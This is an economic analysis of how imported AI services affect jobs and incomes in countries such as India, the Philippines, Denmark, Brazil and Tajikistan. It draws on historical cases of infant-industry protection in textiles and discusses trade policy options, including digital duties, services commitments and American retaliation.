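In this invented example, the firm's revenue rises by 8%, almost exactly as much as India's software exports did, but its junior work falls by 28%. The firm would have had to double its number of projects to keep all its juniors busy. India's exports could also have grown by 8% without any loss of junior work, so we can infer little from export growth about what is happening to juniors.

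A firm can shrink its junior staff without dismissing anyone, by not replacing people who leave. About 13% of TCS's employees, roughly 80,000 people, leave each year, which is four times as many as it cut in 2025. If it stopped replacing a third of them, it would lose more jobs each year than it did in the 2025 layoffs. The number of graduates hired is therefore a better early warning than the number of people laid off.

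Junior jobs can also disappear because work moves to employers who train fewer beginners. In a survey of multinationals' Indian offices, new graduates made up only 16% of expected hiring (IANS, *52 pc of India's GCCs eye workforce expansion in FY27*, 2026). IT services companies supply 41% of these offices' outside hires. The offices rely heavily on firms like TCS to train their future staff, but those firms have less reason to do so if the work is moving elsewhere. A shortage of experienced people might not appear for five or ten years, and companies would report healthy exports in the meantime.

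The same survey found that 52% of the offices planned to expand their workforce in the year to March 2027, while 26% expected to reduce it. The cuts may fall on their most routine work, since Business Standard's *Indian GCCs turn to AI upskilling, reskilling in bid to be 'future-proof'* (2026) reports that many of their lowest-level jobs are being automated.

India's service exporters have so far lost bargaining power over prices, and some routine jobs have come under pressure, but there has been no general fall in sales or employment. A large fall in service exports would hurt India's foreign earnings much more than its total employment, because software and business services exports are equivalent to about 8.5% of GDP, while only around 1% of the country's workers are in IT.

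### Call centres in the Philippines

The Philippines is more exposed than India in that a larger share of its outsourcing industry answers calls and messages for foreign companies. The industry's trade association, IBPAP, put employment in outsourced IT and business services at 1.82 million in 2024, up from 1.7 million the year before. Those totals include programmers, accountants and health-care staff as well as call-centre workers, so employment in one group could have fallen even as the total rose.

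Deepali Bhargava, an economist at the Dutch bank ING, wrote in September 2026 that "AI disruption fears look premature in India and the Philippines". She thinks AI is changing what companies outsource without reducing the total. But most of her evidence in Business Standard's *India's outsourcing industry holds ground as AI reshapes jobs, says ING* (2026) is about India. India's digitally delivered exports have grown by 45% since 2022, compared with 32% worldwide. India has also been moving from data entry and customer support towards analytics, engineering design and research, which would be a bigger shift for a country that specialises in customer support.

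Even AI that only assists call-centre staff can reduce the number needed. Murugan and colleagues cite a study of a large call centre where AI raised the number of problems resolved per hour by 15%. A centre that needed 1,000 people could then handle the same calls with about 870. It would need 15% more calls to keep everyone. Cheaper service might well bring in those calls, since companies could afford to have staff answer questions they now leave to a web page.

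An AI agent that handles whole calls is a greater threat, because extra calls then create no more work for people. The number and length of calls that reach a person would show this change earlier than total employment would, but the companies that run the call centres hold those figures.

### What countries pay for foreign AI

There is much less evidence on home-market loss, and therefore on import flooding. India's total service imports have not surged. The Reserve Bank of India's *Monthly data on India's international trade in services* puts them at $85.3 billion between July and November 2025. The growth rates in the same table imply that they were only about 2% higher than in the same months of 2024, while India's service exports rose by about 7%.

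These figures also cover transport, travel and much else. If Indian buyers spent an extra $1 billion a year on foreign AI, monthly service imports of roughly $17 billion would rise by about $83 million, or 0.5%. Those imports fell by 10% between July and August 2025 alone, so nobody could detect the extra AI spending in these figures, although an increase of $10 billion a year would be easier to detect.

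Some AI use never appears as an import. An American bank may buy AI software in New York for all its staff, including 5,000 people in Bangalore. India records no payment, even if the bank then needs only 4,000 people there. More than two million Indians work in multinationals' offices, so this gap could be large. India also records no import when a local firm downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers.

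AI suppliers' accounts could help if they reported revenue by country. A broad regional total would be much less useful, since it would combine countries with and without AI industries of their own. Even a figure for India would mix different uses of AI. Suppose a supplier earned 100 there, of which 60 came from IT exporters working for foreign clients, 25 from people who used AI alongside their usual work, and 15 from firms that had replaced staff who served Indian customers. Only the 15 would be connected with home-market loss. The figure might also miss some revenue if customers bought the same AI through an American cloud company.

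Researchers have better data on who uses AI than on who pays for it. Microsoft, for example, publishes the share of working-age people in each country who use generative AI. It counts visits to AI sites and apps, whether or not the user pays, and combines American products with Russian, Chinese and French ones. A Russian who uses a Russian chatbot therefore counts the same as a Dane who uses an American one.

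The exposure scores of Murugan and colleagues predict AI usage well, but they add almost no predictive power after controlling for income and the share of people in office jobs. Rich countries with many office workers use AI most. If foreign AI is taking work from local professionals, the losses should therefore appear first in rich countries that import it.

### Denmark and South Asia

Denmark is a good test because it is rich, has many office workers and buys its most widely used chatbots from American companies. In late 2023 and 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, programmers and customer-support staff, for *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared chatbot users with non-users, and workplaces that encouraged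 chatbots with those that didn't, before and after chatbots arrived.

The study found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, with estimates precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 1%. Users reported saving only about 3% of their working time. This is strong evidence that chatbots had not displaced many Danish office workers by 2024, but weak evidence about the effects of AI agents, which can now do whole tasks that a chatbot could only help with.

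The comparison could also miss the kind of loss that a flood of imports causes. If shopkeepers in Aarhus replaced their accounting firm with an American AI agent, the firm's accountants would lose work whether or not they used chatbots themselves. If users and non-users lost customers at the same rate, comparing them would show no difference. To find such a loss, researchers would have to compare whole occupations or towns, as economists did for the China shock.

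Job advertisements give an earlier signal, because employers can stop recruiting long before they dismiss anyone. In its *South Asia Development Update* of October 2025, the World Bank reported that after ChatGPT's release, listings for the jobs AI could most easily replace fell by about 20% relative to listings for other jobs. This is the most worrying result from any of these countries, but a 20% relative fall in advertisements can mean a much smaller fall in jobs. A company with 1,000 staff that hires 80 people in a year instead of its usual 100 will end the year only 2% smaller than it would have been.

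The result also doesn't show whether the losses came from exports or the home market. A Bangalore firm may stop advertising for junior programmers because it lost an American client (an export loss) or because it bought an AI system to serve an Indian client (a home-market effect).

There is also little evidence that countries which make AI have avoided the losses. Murugan and colleagues cite American studies that link exposure to AI with lower employment, whereas the Danish study found no such effect. The comparison is only suggestive for now, because the studies use different methods and the Danish surveys ended in 2024. Murugan and colleagues also note that current data are not good enough to study AI's effect on wages and jobs across many countries.

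### Money sent home by migrants

AI can reduce a country's income even if the country sells no office work abroad and buys no AI. Its citizens working abroad may send less money home if AI reduces wages or jobs where they work. Murugan and colleagues tried to measure this risk by combining each country's own exposure to AI with that of the countries where its migrants work.

Tajikistan is the study's main example. It received $6.8 billion in remittances from workers abroad in 2024, equal to 47.9% of its GDP. About 79% of its remittances came from Russia, according to the latest detailed estimates. Without remittances, Tajikistan scores 0.222 for exposure to AI, well below most countries, because few of its people work in offices. Russia scores 0.298. Including remittances raises Tajikistan's score to 0.300, higher than about three-quarters of the countries in the study. The same adjustment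 raises the scores of 18 of the 19 countries where remittances exceed a tenth of GDP.

Remittances are about a quarter of GDP in Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador, and more than 80% of them come from the United States. If migrants from these countries sent home 10% less, each country would lose income worth about 2.5% of its GDP. Tajikistan would lose almost 5% of its GDP from the same percentage fall in remittances.

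The scores probably exaggerate the danger to Tajik migrants in Russia. Russia's exposure is an average for all its workers, and it is high mainly because of office workers. Many Tajik migrants work on building sites, where current AI can do little of the job. A measure based on the migrants' own occupations would be much more informative. AI could still hurt them indirectly if Russian office workers lost income and bought fewer new flats, or started to compete for manual jobs.

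The result also depends on the calculation. Averaging the Tajik and foreign scores, with 47.9% of the weight on the foreign one, would give about 0.26 rather than 0.300. The estimates of which countries the remittances come from date from 2021, and researchers produced them by dividing each country's total receipts according to where its migrants lived. AI could harm poor countries by reducing the remittances they receive, but nobody has yet shown that it has done so.

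### Figures to watch

India's monthly export figures are too erratic for a single month to mean much. Growth in service exports slowed from 13.7% in August 2026 to 7.2% in September, according to webindia123's *India's services exports rise 7.2% to USD 39.3 billion in September* (2026). In the autumn of 2025, growth had dropped from 12.7% to 2.2% in one month, but exports still grew strongly over the year as a whole.

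The next annual survey should show whether the standstill in outsourced business processes was temporary. A fall in rupees would be more serious than one in dollars, especially if it included bookkeeping and customer support. Adding a survey question about how much exporters' prices had changed would let economists distinguish a drop in prices from a drop in the amount of work.

If optimists such as Nomura are right, the drag on revenue from price cuts should begin to ease by mid-2027, and growth should be faster in the year to March 2028 than in this one. If clients are instead negotiating a second round of cuts by then, Indian firms will need large increases in volume just to maintain their revenue.

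The most useful figures on home-market loss would come from small firms that serve only local customers, such as bookkeepers in São Paulo or Aarhus. Tax records could show whether these firms are losing clients, and researchers could survey those clients about whether they had switched to an AI agent and who supplied it. Two or three years of such data from several importing countries would reveal more about import flooding than any existing trade statistic. Graduate recruitment at these firms would probably change first, since a firm that expects to lose clients can stop hiring well before it has to lay anyone off.

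## Can importing countries build their own AI industry?

India lost much of its cloth market to Lancashire and then won most of it back, using British machines. In 1854 the Bombay businessman Cowasji Nanabhai Davar founded the city's first cotton mill. It began production in February 1856 under British engineers and skilled mill hands, according to MDWiki's *Bombay Spinning and Weaving Company*. Bombay had 13 mills by 1870. Lancashire's mill owners opposed the new competitors, but British textile machinery makers supported them, according to *The Cotton Mills* (1995).

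The mills grew under almost free trade, because India did not raise its tariffs much until the 1920s. The table gives Nagar's figures, with yarn in millions of pounds, cloth in millions of square yards and workers in thousands. A minus sign means net imports.

| Year | Mill yarn | Net yarn exports | Mill cloth | Mill workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 81 | 34 | 124 | 44 |
| 1900 | 573 | 247 | 551 | 162 |
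| 1920 | 660 | 137 | 1,700 | 311 |
| 1940 | 1,235 | −16 | 3,949 | 531 |

By 1910 India was the world's second-largest exporter of cotton yarn, after Britain, according to *Trade disruption, industrialisation, and the setting sun of British colonial rule* (Bonfatti and Brey, 2020). China was an especially important customer. After 1900 Indian mills wove more of their yarn themselves, and their cloth displaced Lancashire's.

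Indian mills spun yarn before they wove cloth because yarn faced weaker competition. On Nagar's figures, imports supplied about 16% of the yarn Indian weavers used in 1860, but 44% of the cloth Indians bought, measured by area. A new spinning mill therefore competed mainly with women at spinning wheels and could sell its yarn to millions of handloom weavers, while a weaving mill would have competed directly with Lancashire. Machines also saved more labour in spinning than in weaving. Being near the cotton fields probably helped too. Raw cotton made up 75 to 85% of the cost of yarn but only 20 to 40% of the cost of finished textiles, according to *Raw cotton markets, industrial strategies, and trade organisation in India and Japan* (2025).

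Gupta's *An Economic History of India* rejects the claim that colonial policy stopped India from industrialising, and the mills are good evidence against it. But free trade may have kept Indian industry small. In 1911 large workplaces, including mines and plantations, employed only about 0.55% of the population in the main British provinces. Buying machines also did not guarantee higher productivity. Japanese spinning mills raised output per worker fivefold between the early 1890s and the late 1930s, while productivity in Indian mills barely changed.

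### What an infant industry has to learn

Infant-industry protection temporarily shelters a new domestic industry from imports to give it time to learn to compete. High initial costs alone don't justify it, because a firm that expects to become competitive can borrow to cover its early losses. The case is stronger if firms learn from each other, because the first firm then pays for knowledge that its rivals get for less. In the late eighteenth century, for example, a mill owner in Toulouse recruited 12 engineers from Britain. Once they had built his mill, a firm in Aix hired three of them.

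Protection also has to last until the domestic product can compete with imports. Suppose a Brazilian AI agent costs 50 a month to supply, an imported one costs 30, and practice cuts the Brazilian cost by 15% a year. If the import price stays at 30, the Brazilian agent is cheaper after four years. If the import price falls by 10% a year, catching up takes nine years. If it falls by 15% or more, the Brazilian agent never catches up, and its customers pay extra for as long as the protection lasts.

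Governments also find it hard to end protection because the firms that benefit lobby to keep it. Nagar recounts that a student once asked the economist Alfred Marshall to support tariffs for India's cotton mills. Marshall replied that an industry with a quarter of a million workers was too large to count as an infant industry.

Evidence on protection is hard to interpret because governments choose which industries to protect. If a protected industry thrives, it might have thrived anyway. Two wars are better tests because they cut off British goods for reasons largely unrelated to the industries that benefited.

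### Indian districts in the First World War

During the First World War, British factories switched to military production, and shipping became scarce and dangerous. At constant prices, India's imports from Britain fell from £60 million in 1913 to £18 million in 1918, then largely recovered by 1920. Indian factories' wartime gains should have lasted if the factories had previously lacked practice, but should have disappeared when imports returned if they were simply unsuited to making these goods.

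Bonfatti and Brey measured how India's trade with Britain changed between 1913 and 1917 in each of 105 industries, then looked at where people in those industries had worked in 1911. A district scored high if many of its people worked in industries that lost British competitors, such as metalworking.

Industry grew faster in the exposed districts. An extra £1 of exposure per person raised industrial workers' share of the population by 0.45 percentage points between 1911 and 1921. The average district's exposure was only £0.11, so the average effect was 0.05 points. That is perhaps 120,000 jobs in an area with 246 million people, but the industrial share rose only from 0.64% to 0.81%, so the trade shock accounts for 29% of the growth. If the calculation covers only manufacturing and the fall in manufactured imports, the figure is 40%.

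The gains lasted into the 1930s. The effect of £1 of exposure, measured from 1913, was 0.42 points in both 1921 and 1926, and 0.38 in 1936. The 1926 result is the most persuasive because British goods had returned by then and India had not yet protected most industries. Exposed districts were still more industrial in 2011, but so much had happened since the war that it may not be the reason.

Several details suggest that Indians had learned how to run factories. The shock increased the number of Indian managers and Indian-owned firms, but not British ones. Accidents per worker rose in exposed districts between 1913 and 1917, then fell back by 1921, as they would if new workers were learning to handle the machines. Bonfatti and Brey called this explanation tentative in 2020, but in the published version, *Trade Disruption, Industrialisation, and the Setting Sun of British Colonial Rule* (2024),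 they are firmer and say that all their evidence points to higher Indian productivity.

The study compares districts, so it would overstate the national gain if exposed districts drew capital or managers from the others. Learning was also not always enough for a firm to survive. The Tata steelworks grew quickly during the war but needed tariffs from 1924 to withstand a collapse in world steel prices. Bonfatti and Brey do not conclude that India should have chosen protection, and they note that the extreme protection it adopted after independence backfired.

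### French spinning behind Napoleon's blockade

France had tried to copy British cotton spinning before its mills had any protection from British competition. The state sent spies, subsidised machines and paid the wages of at least 100 foreign machine builders. Yet in 1790 France had about 900 spinning jennies, early machines that spun several threads at once, while Britain had 18,000. French mills had access to blueprints but few experienced workers, because Britain banned the export of spinning machines and the emigration of skilled workers. Parliament let skilled workers emigrate from 1824 but kept the ban on exporting spinning machines until 1843, eleven years before Davar founded his mill in Bombay.

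In 1806 Napoleon closed the ports he controlled to British goods. Smugglers still brought them in, mostly through southern Europe, so the north of France lost much more of its British competition than the south did. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász 2015) used shipping records to find the cheapest route from London to each French department before and during the blockade. It counted a kilometre by sea as 0.15 kilometres by land, because sea transport was much cheaper. By this measure, the average distance rose from 379 to 1,055 kilometres.

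Spinning capacity in the French Empire grew from 380,000 spindles in 1803 to about 1.4 million in 1812, with the largest increases along the Channel coast. Juhász ranked departments by how much their distance from London had increased. Predicted growth in spindles per person was higher for a department three-quarters of the way up that ranking than for one a quarter of the way up, and the difference was about equal to the average department's spindles per person in 1812. Wool spinning and leather tanning, which faced less British competition, did not follow this pattern. Government favour can't explain the result, because Napoleon disliked cotton's dependence on imported fibre and offered a million francs for a machine that could spin flax.

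The industry stayed where it had grown during the blockade. Each extra spindle that a department gained from the blockade by 1812 led to about three more in 1840 and five or six more in 1887. But Juhász (2018), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, finds that these areas had higher industrial value added per person only into the second half of the nineteenth century, not later. France also kept tariffs on British cotton after the war, so the survival of the northern mills doesn't prove that they could have competed without help. The growth of French cotton exports is better evidence, since French tariffs couldn't make foreigners buy French cloth.

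In both cases, factories lost their foreign competitors but could still get foreign know-how. Indian industry grew fastest from 1917 to 1919 and was still booming when machinery imports recovered. French mills had already brought in British engineers, but they lacked practice. *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2024) describes how French spinners had to reorganise production by trial and error.

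Juhász warns against using her results to argue for protection today. She told Smith (2018, *Testing the infant-industry argument*) that companies can now move technology and skilled people around the world much more easily, so a country may be able to catch up without protection. Deliberate protection has also coincided with very different outcomes, including very fast growth in South Korea and Taiwan and stagnation in Latin America.

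### Chips, data centres, models and applications

A country that wants its own AI industry doesn't have to make everything, just as Bombay did not have to make spinning machines.

Chips are the hardest part of an AI industry to build at home. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the most advanced ones, including Nvidia's, with equipment from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. A country can buy chips if it has the money and the American government allows the sale. Few countries could build a competitive chip industry within a decade.

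Data centres are easier to build because a country can buy the servers and cooling equipment, or invite a foreign cloud company to build the whole site. It still needs reliable electricity, capital and enough customers to keep the expensive chips in use. If a foreign company owns the site, much of the profit goes abroad even though the computing happens at home.

AI developers publish many of their methods, and some publish their finished models. The scarce inputs are experienced researchers and enough computing power to run experiments that may fail. In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model at $5.6 million. That figure excluded the earlier research and experiments, which a newcomer would find hardest to reproduce.

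Applications, such as an agent that files Brazilian payroll taxes, need the least capital. A small team can build one on another company's model. The team needs people who know the tax rules and how clients keep their records, and it needs clients who trust it with their accounts. Local firms have an advantage here, especially in countries too small to attract foreign suppliers.

Applications are therefore the closest equivalent of Bombay's yarn. A local firm can start with work that people still do by hand or that foreign AI agents do badly, and attempt harder products later.

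### Running someone else's model

An open-weight model has public parameters, the numbers set during its training. Anyone with enough computing power can run it. If the licence allows, a Brazilian company can download such a model, train it further on Brazilian tax documents and run it in São Paulo without paying the developer for each use. It can also keep using the model if the developer raises prices or goes out of business. The company learns to adapt and operate a model, but not to train one from scratch.

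Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the leading American models. How much this lag matters depends on the job. The best agent's success rate on freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months. A model six months behind would have managed about 23% if progress had been linear, or 11% if it had been exponential. An agent that succeeds 11% of the time may not be worth trying, but the same lag matters little for tasks that older models already do well, which may soon include reconciling invoices, if they don't already. Local suppliers will find it harder to win customers who insist on the best model.

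Running the model also costs money. A company that rents eight chips at $2 an hour each and keeps them on all the time pays about $11,700 a month. With 100 clients, that is $117 each, which could be more than a foreign subscription. With 5,000 clients, it is $2.34 each, if the same chips can handle the work. Companies in small countries can lower the cost per client by sharing rented computers or selling to neighbouring countries.

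### China's draft export controls

Countries that rely on Chinese models depend on China to keep publishing them. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

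The exemption protects companies that already use a published model, and China would have no practical way to recall the copies anyway. The risk is losing access to future models. A country that relies on models six months behind the leaders would be eighteen months behind a year after new releases stopped. It would have to find another source or learn to improve the old models itself.

The draft would restrict deploying controlled models abroad, but not accessing them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A Brazilian firm might be able to use China's newest model online but not run it in Brazil, which would leave it as dependent on its supplier as a customer of an American company. The final rules could differ. Until they take effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*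 (October 2026).

### Public money in India and South Korea

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of about 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years. That is less than half of one per cent of what the country's IT industry earns in a year. Spending started slowly, with revised figures in India's budget papers totalling about 9.7 billion rupees for the first two financial years, under a tenth of the five-year budget.

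The programme's clearest result is cheaper computing. It aimed to provide at least 10,000 AI chips and had arranged access to about 38,000 by the end of 2025, mostly by subsidising the use of chips in private data centres. Start-ups and researchers could rent them for around 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour.

The government also chose a Bangalore start-up, Sarvam AI, to build a national language model, and gave it access to 4,096 Nvidia chips. In May 2025 Sarvam released a model that it had made by further training an open-weight model from the French company Mistral on Indian languages. In February 2026 it presented two larger models that it had trained from scratch. India can evidently produce working models for a modest sum. The effect on its import bill depends mainly on whether Indian firms pay for these models instead of American ones, which can't be inferred from a successful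 launch.

South Korea put more emphasis on making the model itself. In August 2025 its government picked five teams to develop national models, with planned support of about 530 billion won ($380 million). It dropped two of the teams in January 2026. One was Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest internet company. The government wanted models built without any foreign weights, and Naver Cloud had used a component from an open-weight model by the Chinese company Alibaba.

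Bombay's mills would have failed a test like Korea's, since their machines and many of their first experts were British. The Korean rule makes sense if the aim is to train researchers or prepare for foreign models becoming unavailable. If the aim is to keep more income at home, the rule could waste money on reproducing models that firms can download.

### Who profits from an application built on a foreign model?

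The main objection to starting with applications is that the profit goes to whoever owns the model. Deshmukh makes a similar complaint about Indian IT firms that build on American platforms. Suppose the São Paulo accounting firm buys its agent for 30 a month from a Brazilian company, which pays 18 of that to an American model owner. Before counting anything the former bookkeepers earn elsewhere, Brazil's income is then 82, compared with 70 if the firm bought the agent directly from California. The Brazilian application keeps 12 at home, but more than half of the price still goes abroad.

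An open-weight model can raise Brazil's income even if the Brazilian company doesn't use it. Suppose the company could run one by paying 6 abroad for computing and 4 to Brazilian staff for extra checking. It would then pay the American owner no more than 10 for the same result. If the owner cuts its price to 10, Brazil's income rises to 90. If the owner doesn't, the company switches to the open-weight model and Brazil's income is 94.

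Bombay's mill owners had similar protection from price increases because they bought their machines outright, whereas the owner of a rented AI model can raise its price at the next renewal. Early spinning machines were also cheap. Juhász cites an estimate that the original jenny cost about seven weeks of a spinner's wages and lasted ten years.

The objection is harder to answer when the AI developer also sells applications. The firms that sold machinery to Bombay's mills gained when new mills opened. An AI developer can watch which applications sell well and then offer its own accounting agent, perhaps for less than it charges the Brazilian company to use the model. An open-weight model would keep the Brazilian company's costs down, but it would not bring back clients who had left for the developer's agent. Clients are most likely to stay with the Brazilian company if the work depends on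 local records and contacts, or on someone in Brazil taking legal responsibility for the accounts.

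## What governments can do about foreign AI services

Bombay's mill owners competed with Lancashire for more than sixty years under tariffs that London could overrule. Governments today have much more freedom to tax or restrict foreign AI services, but trade agreements and the threat of American retaliation limit how they can use it.

### Cotton duties in British India

In the early nineteenth century, Britain taxed Indian cloth far more heavily than India taxed British cloth. By Dutt's figures, Britain charged a duty of about 72% on plain Indian calicoes in 1812 and 67.5% in 1824. Britain had cut the rate to 10% by 1832, but in 1840 the duty on British cotton goods in India was only 3.5%.

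The Indian government raised its cloth duty to 10% in 1859 to help pay for suppressing the revolt of 1857. It cut the duty back to 5% in 1862, but in 1874 Manchester's Chamber of Commerce began campaigning against even that. The chamber argued that the duty protected Bombay's new mills and made clothes more expensive for poor Indians. In 1879 the Viceroy, Lord Lytton, exempted coarser cloth, overruling most of his council. Three years later the government abolished nearly all import duties.

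The government restored the duties in 1894 because of a budget deficit, and Lancashire demanded an offsetting tax on its Indian competitors. Under the settlement of 1896, the government charged a 3.5% duty on imported cloth and a 3.5% excise on cloth from Indian mills. This raised revenue without giving Indian mills an advantage over Lancashire. Handloom weavers did not pay the excise, so they had a slight advantage over both.

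In 1917 the government raised the import duty to 7.5% and left the excise unchanged. In 1919 a committee of the British Parliament recommended that London stop interfering when India's government and legislature agreed on a tariff. India abolished the excise in 1926, and by the end of 1931 the duty on British cloth was 25%.

Control over tariffs would have helped the mills more than it would have helped hand workers. Even a 25% duty could not have protected a spinner in Nimar, where local yarn cost four times as much as English yarn, but it could easily have changed whether a customer bought cloth from Bombay or from Lancashire.

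### An independent empire with a 5% tariff

The Ottoman Empire had little more control over its tariffs than India did, although it was never a British colony. In 1838 it signed a commercial treaty with Britain that limited duties on British goods to 5% and abolished the Ottoman state's trading monopolies. The Sultan wanted British support against Muhammad Ali, the governor of Egypt, whose army had defeated the Sultan's. Other European powers obtained similar terms. The empire then needed the European powers' consent to raise its duties, which reached only 8% in the 1860s and 11% in 1907.

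Williamson estimates that Ottoman cloth producers, who were not under British rule, lost about as much of their home market as Indian producers did, or more. Low tariffs were not necessarily the cause, since machine-made cloth was much cheaper even with a small duty. Mexico was free to protect its cloth makers with tariffs, did so, and lost much less of its market. But imports were also expensive to move inland there, so tariffs don't explain all of the difference.

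Most governments today are closer to the Sultan's position than to colonial India's. They can set their own taxes, but they have signed agreements that limit this freedom in exchange for things they wanted more.

### The ban on digital customs duties

In 1998 the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promised not to charge customs duties on "electronic transmissions", and they kept renewing the promise. Jose (2026), in *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*, explains that the promise was politically important but had no legal force, because no member could bring a WTO case against another for breaking it. Still, no member charged such a duty. Indonesia came closest in 2018, when it created a tariff heading for downloaded software but set the rate at zero.

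The promise expired on 30 March 2026, after ministers meeting in Cameroon failed to agree on an extension (Junio 2026, *MC14 in Yaoundé*). The United States wanted to extend it until the end of 2030, while Brazil and Türkiye wanted a two-year extension. It also lapsed after failed conferences in 1999 and 2003, but members later renewed it both times. This time, members disagree about the promise itself. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that they took no decision on it in October either.

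WTO members never agreed on what their promise not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions covered. The narrowest reading stopped a country from charging duty on the signal that delivered a set of accounts from an AI agent, but let it charge duty on the accounts themselves. The broadest reading, which the United States favours, ruled out both. The European Union has argued that customs duties don't apply to services at all, in which case the promise made no difference to most AI services.

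Two groups of countries have since made their own promises, and both use the broad reading. In March, 67 WTO members agreed on interim arrangements for an Agreement on Electronic Commerce, which Junio says will enter into force once 45 members ratify it. Its legal status is uncertain, and the United States told the others that it "is not a WTO agreement", according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). Since 8 May, a smaller group has also promised not to charge duties on each other's transmissions. It had 23 members that month, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Mexico, but not India or Brazil.

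Regional agreements are starting to distinguish between foreign suppliers. The African Continental Free Trade Area's digital protocol promises duty-free treatment only for digital products that originate in a member country. A Kenyan AI accounting agent could therefore enter Nigeria duty-free even if Nigeria taxed an American one. The members would have to decide whether an agent that a Kenyan company built on an American model counts as Kenyan.

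### Promises about services

The General Agreement on Trade in Services, in force since 1995, is a more serious legal constraint. Each World Trade Organization member lists the services it will open to foreign suppliers and any conditions it attaches. A country that has listed computer services without conditions can't tax or regulate foreign suppliers less favourably than its own, while a country that hasn't listed them has much more freedom. Many developing countries have made relatively few commitments on services delivered electronically across borders.

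India and other developing countries worry that a broad ban on digital duties would take away this freedom without a proper negotiation. Supporters reply that companies need predictable rules, and that sorting digital products into goods and services is unworkable. An AI agent that writes software, gives tax advice and files the forms is hard to classify, because a country may have made a different promise about each of those tasks.

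### American retaliation

Some governments have tried to tax foreign technology companies through digital services taxes. These typically take a few per cent of a large company's revenue from local users, whether or not the company has an office in the country. Most apply to advertising, social media or online marketplaces, so governments would have to widen them to cover AI accounting agents.

The United States regards these taxes as discrimination against its companies. Section 301 of its Trade Act of 1974 allows the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) to impose tariffs on countries whose policies it considers unfair. In January 2021 USTR published findings against the digital taxes of Austria, India, Italy, Spain, Turkey and Britain. It suspended retaliation in favour of international tax talks. ITIF, a Washington think tank that wants tougher action, points out that those talks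 have yet to produce results (ITIF 2026). India abolished its last digital tax in April 2025. Canada dropped its own that June, two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

On 26 June 2026 Trump threatened an immediate 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposes a digital services tax. The tariff would override existing trade deals, according to CBS News' *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax*. The EU had just ratified a trade deal with the United States but refused to back down (Stan, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*).

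New US tariffs would probably not be immediate. Earlier in 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that Trump had imposed under emergency powers, which left Section 301 as the main alternative, and that law requires an investigation and public comments first. Covington's *Current and Forthcoming Section 301 Trade Actions by the Trump Administration* (2026) describes an unusually quick case, over goods made with forced labour, in which tariffs followed about four and a half months after the investigation opened.

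A 25% US tariff on Brazilian goods took effect on 22 July 2026, with exemptions for aircraft, medicines and some farm products. The investigation behind it covered digital trade and electronic payments, but also ethanol, deforestation, corruption and patents, so nobody can say how much of the tariff is due to digital policy. In November, USTR (2026) found against another 14 economies over excess manufacturing capacity rather than digital taxes.

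The United States could also retaliate against foreign services. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* reports that the US trade office warned that American law permits fees or restrictions on such services. The office named several European companies, including the AI developer Mistral. India would have more to lose than almost any other country because it sells so much office work to American companies.

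The United States has also used tariff threats to obtain written commitments on digital trade. Jose cites an analysis of its recent deals with nine trading partners, covering subjects such as digital services taxes and customs duties on digital services. In several, the partner agrees never to impose duties on electronic transmissions. Indonesia agreed to delete its unused tariff heading for these transmissions.

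### Taxing AI purchases

A government can tax foreign AI services without customs checks by requiring the buyer, such as a São Paulo accounting firm with a Californian supplier, to declare what it spends and pay the tax itself. Many countries already collect value-added tax (VAT) on imported services this way. Since the early 2000s, Brazil has also charged a 10% levy on many payments abroad for technology and technical services.

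Who pays the tax depends on how much competition the supplier faces. The table applies Levy Yeyati's pricing rule to a 20% tax and compares the result with a market where competition has driven the price down to cost. It uses the earlier example, in which bookkeepers cost 60 a month, the agent costs 10 to run and the supplier's bargaining share is 0.4.

| | Powerful supplier, no tax | Powerful supplier, 20% tax | Competing suppliers, no tax | Competing suppliers, 20% tax |
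|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm pays | 30 | 31.2 | 10 | 12 |
| Government receives | 0 | 5.2 | 0 | 2 |
| Supplier receives | 30 | 26 | 10 | 10 |

The powerful supplier cuts its price, so Brazil gains 4 at the supplier's expense. The competing suppliers have no profit to give up, so the Brazilian firm pays the whole tax. But a large supplier may refuse to cut its price for one country in case others demand the same. If it kept its price before tax at 30, the Brazilian firm would pay 36.

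The tax would do little to protect the bookkeepers. The supplier can cut its price to its running cost, so the agent remains cheaper than the bookkeepers until the tax exceeds 500%. If the government taxes the supplier's revenue instead, the supplier may pass the tax on to its customers. After Britain introduced a 2% digital services tax in 2020, Google added a 2% charge to advertisements shown there.

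Firms can avoid the tax in several ways. A multinational can buy the agent through its office in another country. A supplier can bundle the agent with ordinary software and attribute most of the price to the software. Staff can use personal subscriptions, and a firm that downloads an open-weight model pays nobody abroad for it.

Retaliation could cost a country far more than a tax on foreign AI raises. Suppose the country spends $2 billion a year on foreign AI and sells the United States $30 billion of goods. A 10% tax on the AI raises at most $200 million. If the United States then puts a 25% tariff on half of those goods, the tariff comes to $3.75 billion a year if trade volumes stay the same. If the country's exporters have to lower their prices enough to absorb just over 5% of that, the country loses more than the tax raised. The risk is smaller for a country that sells little to the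 United States.

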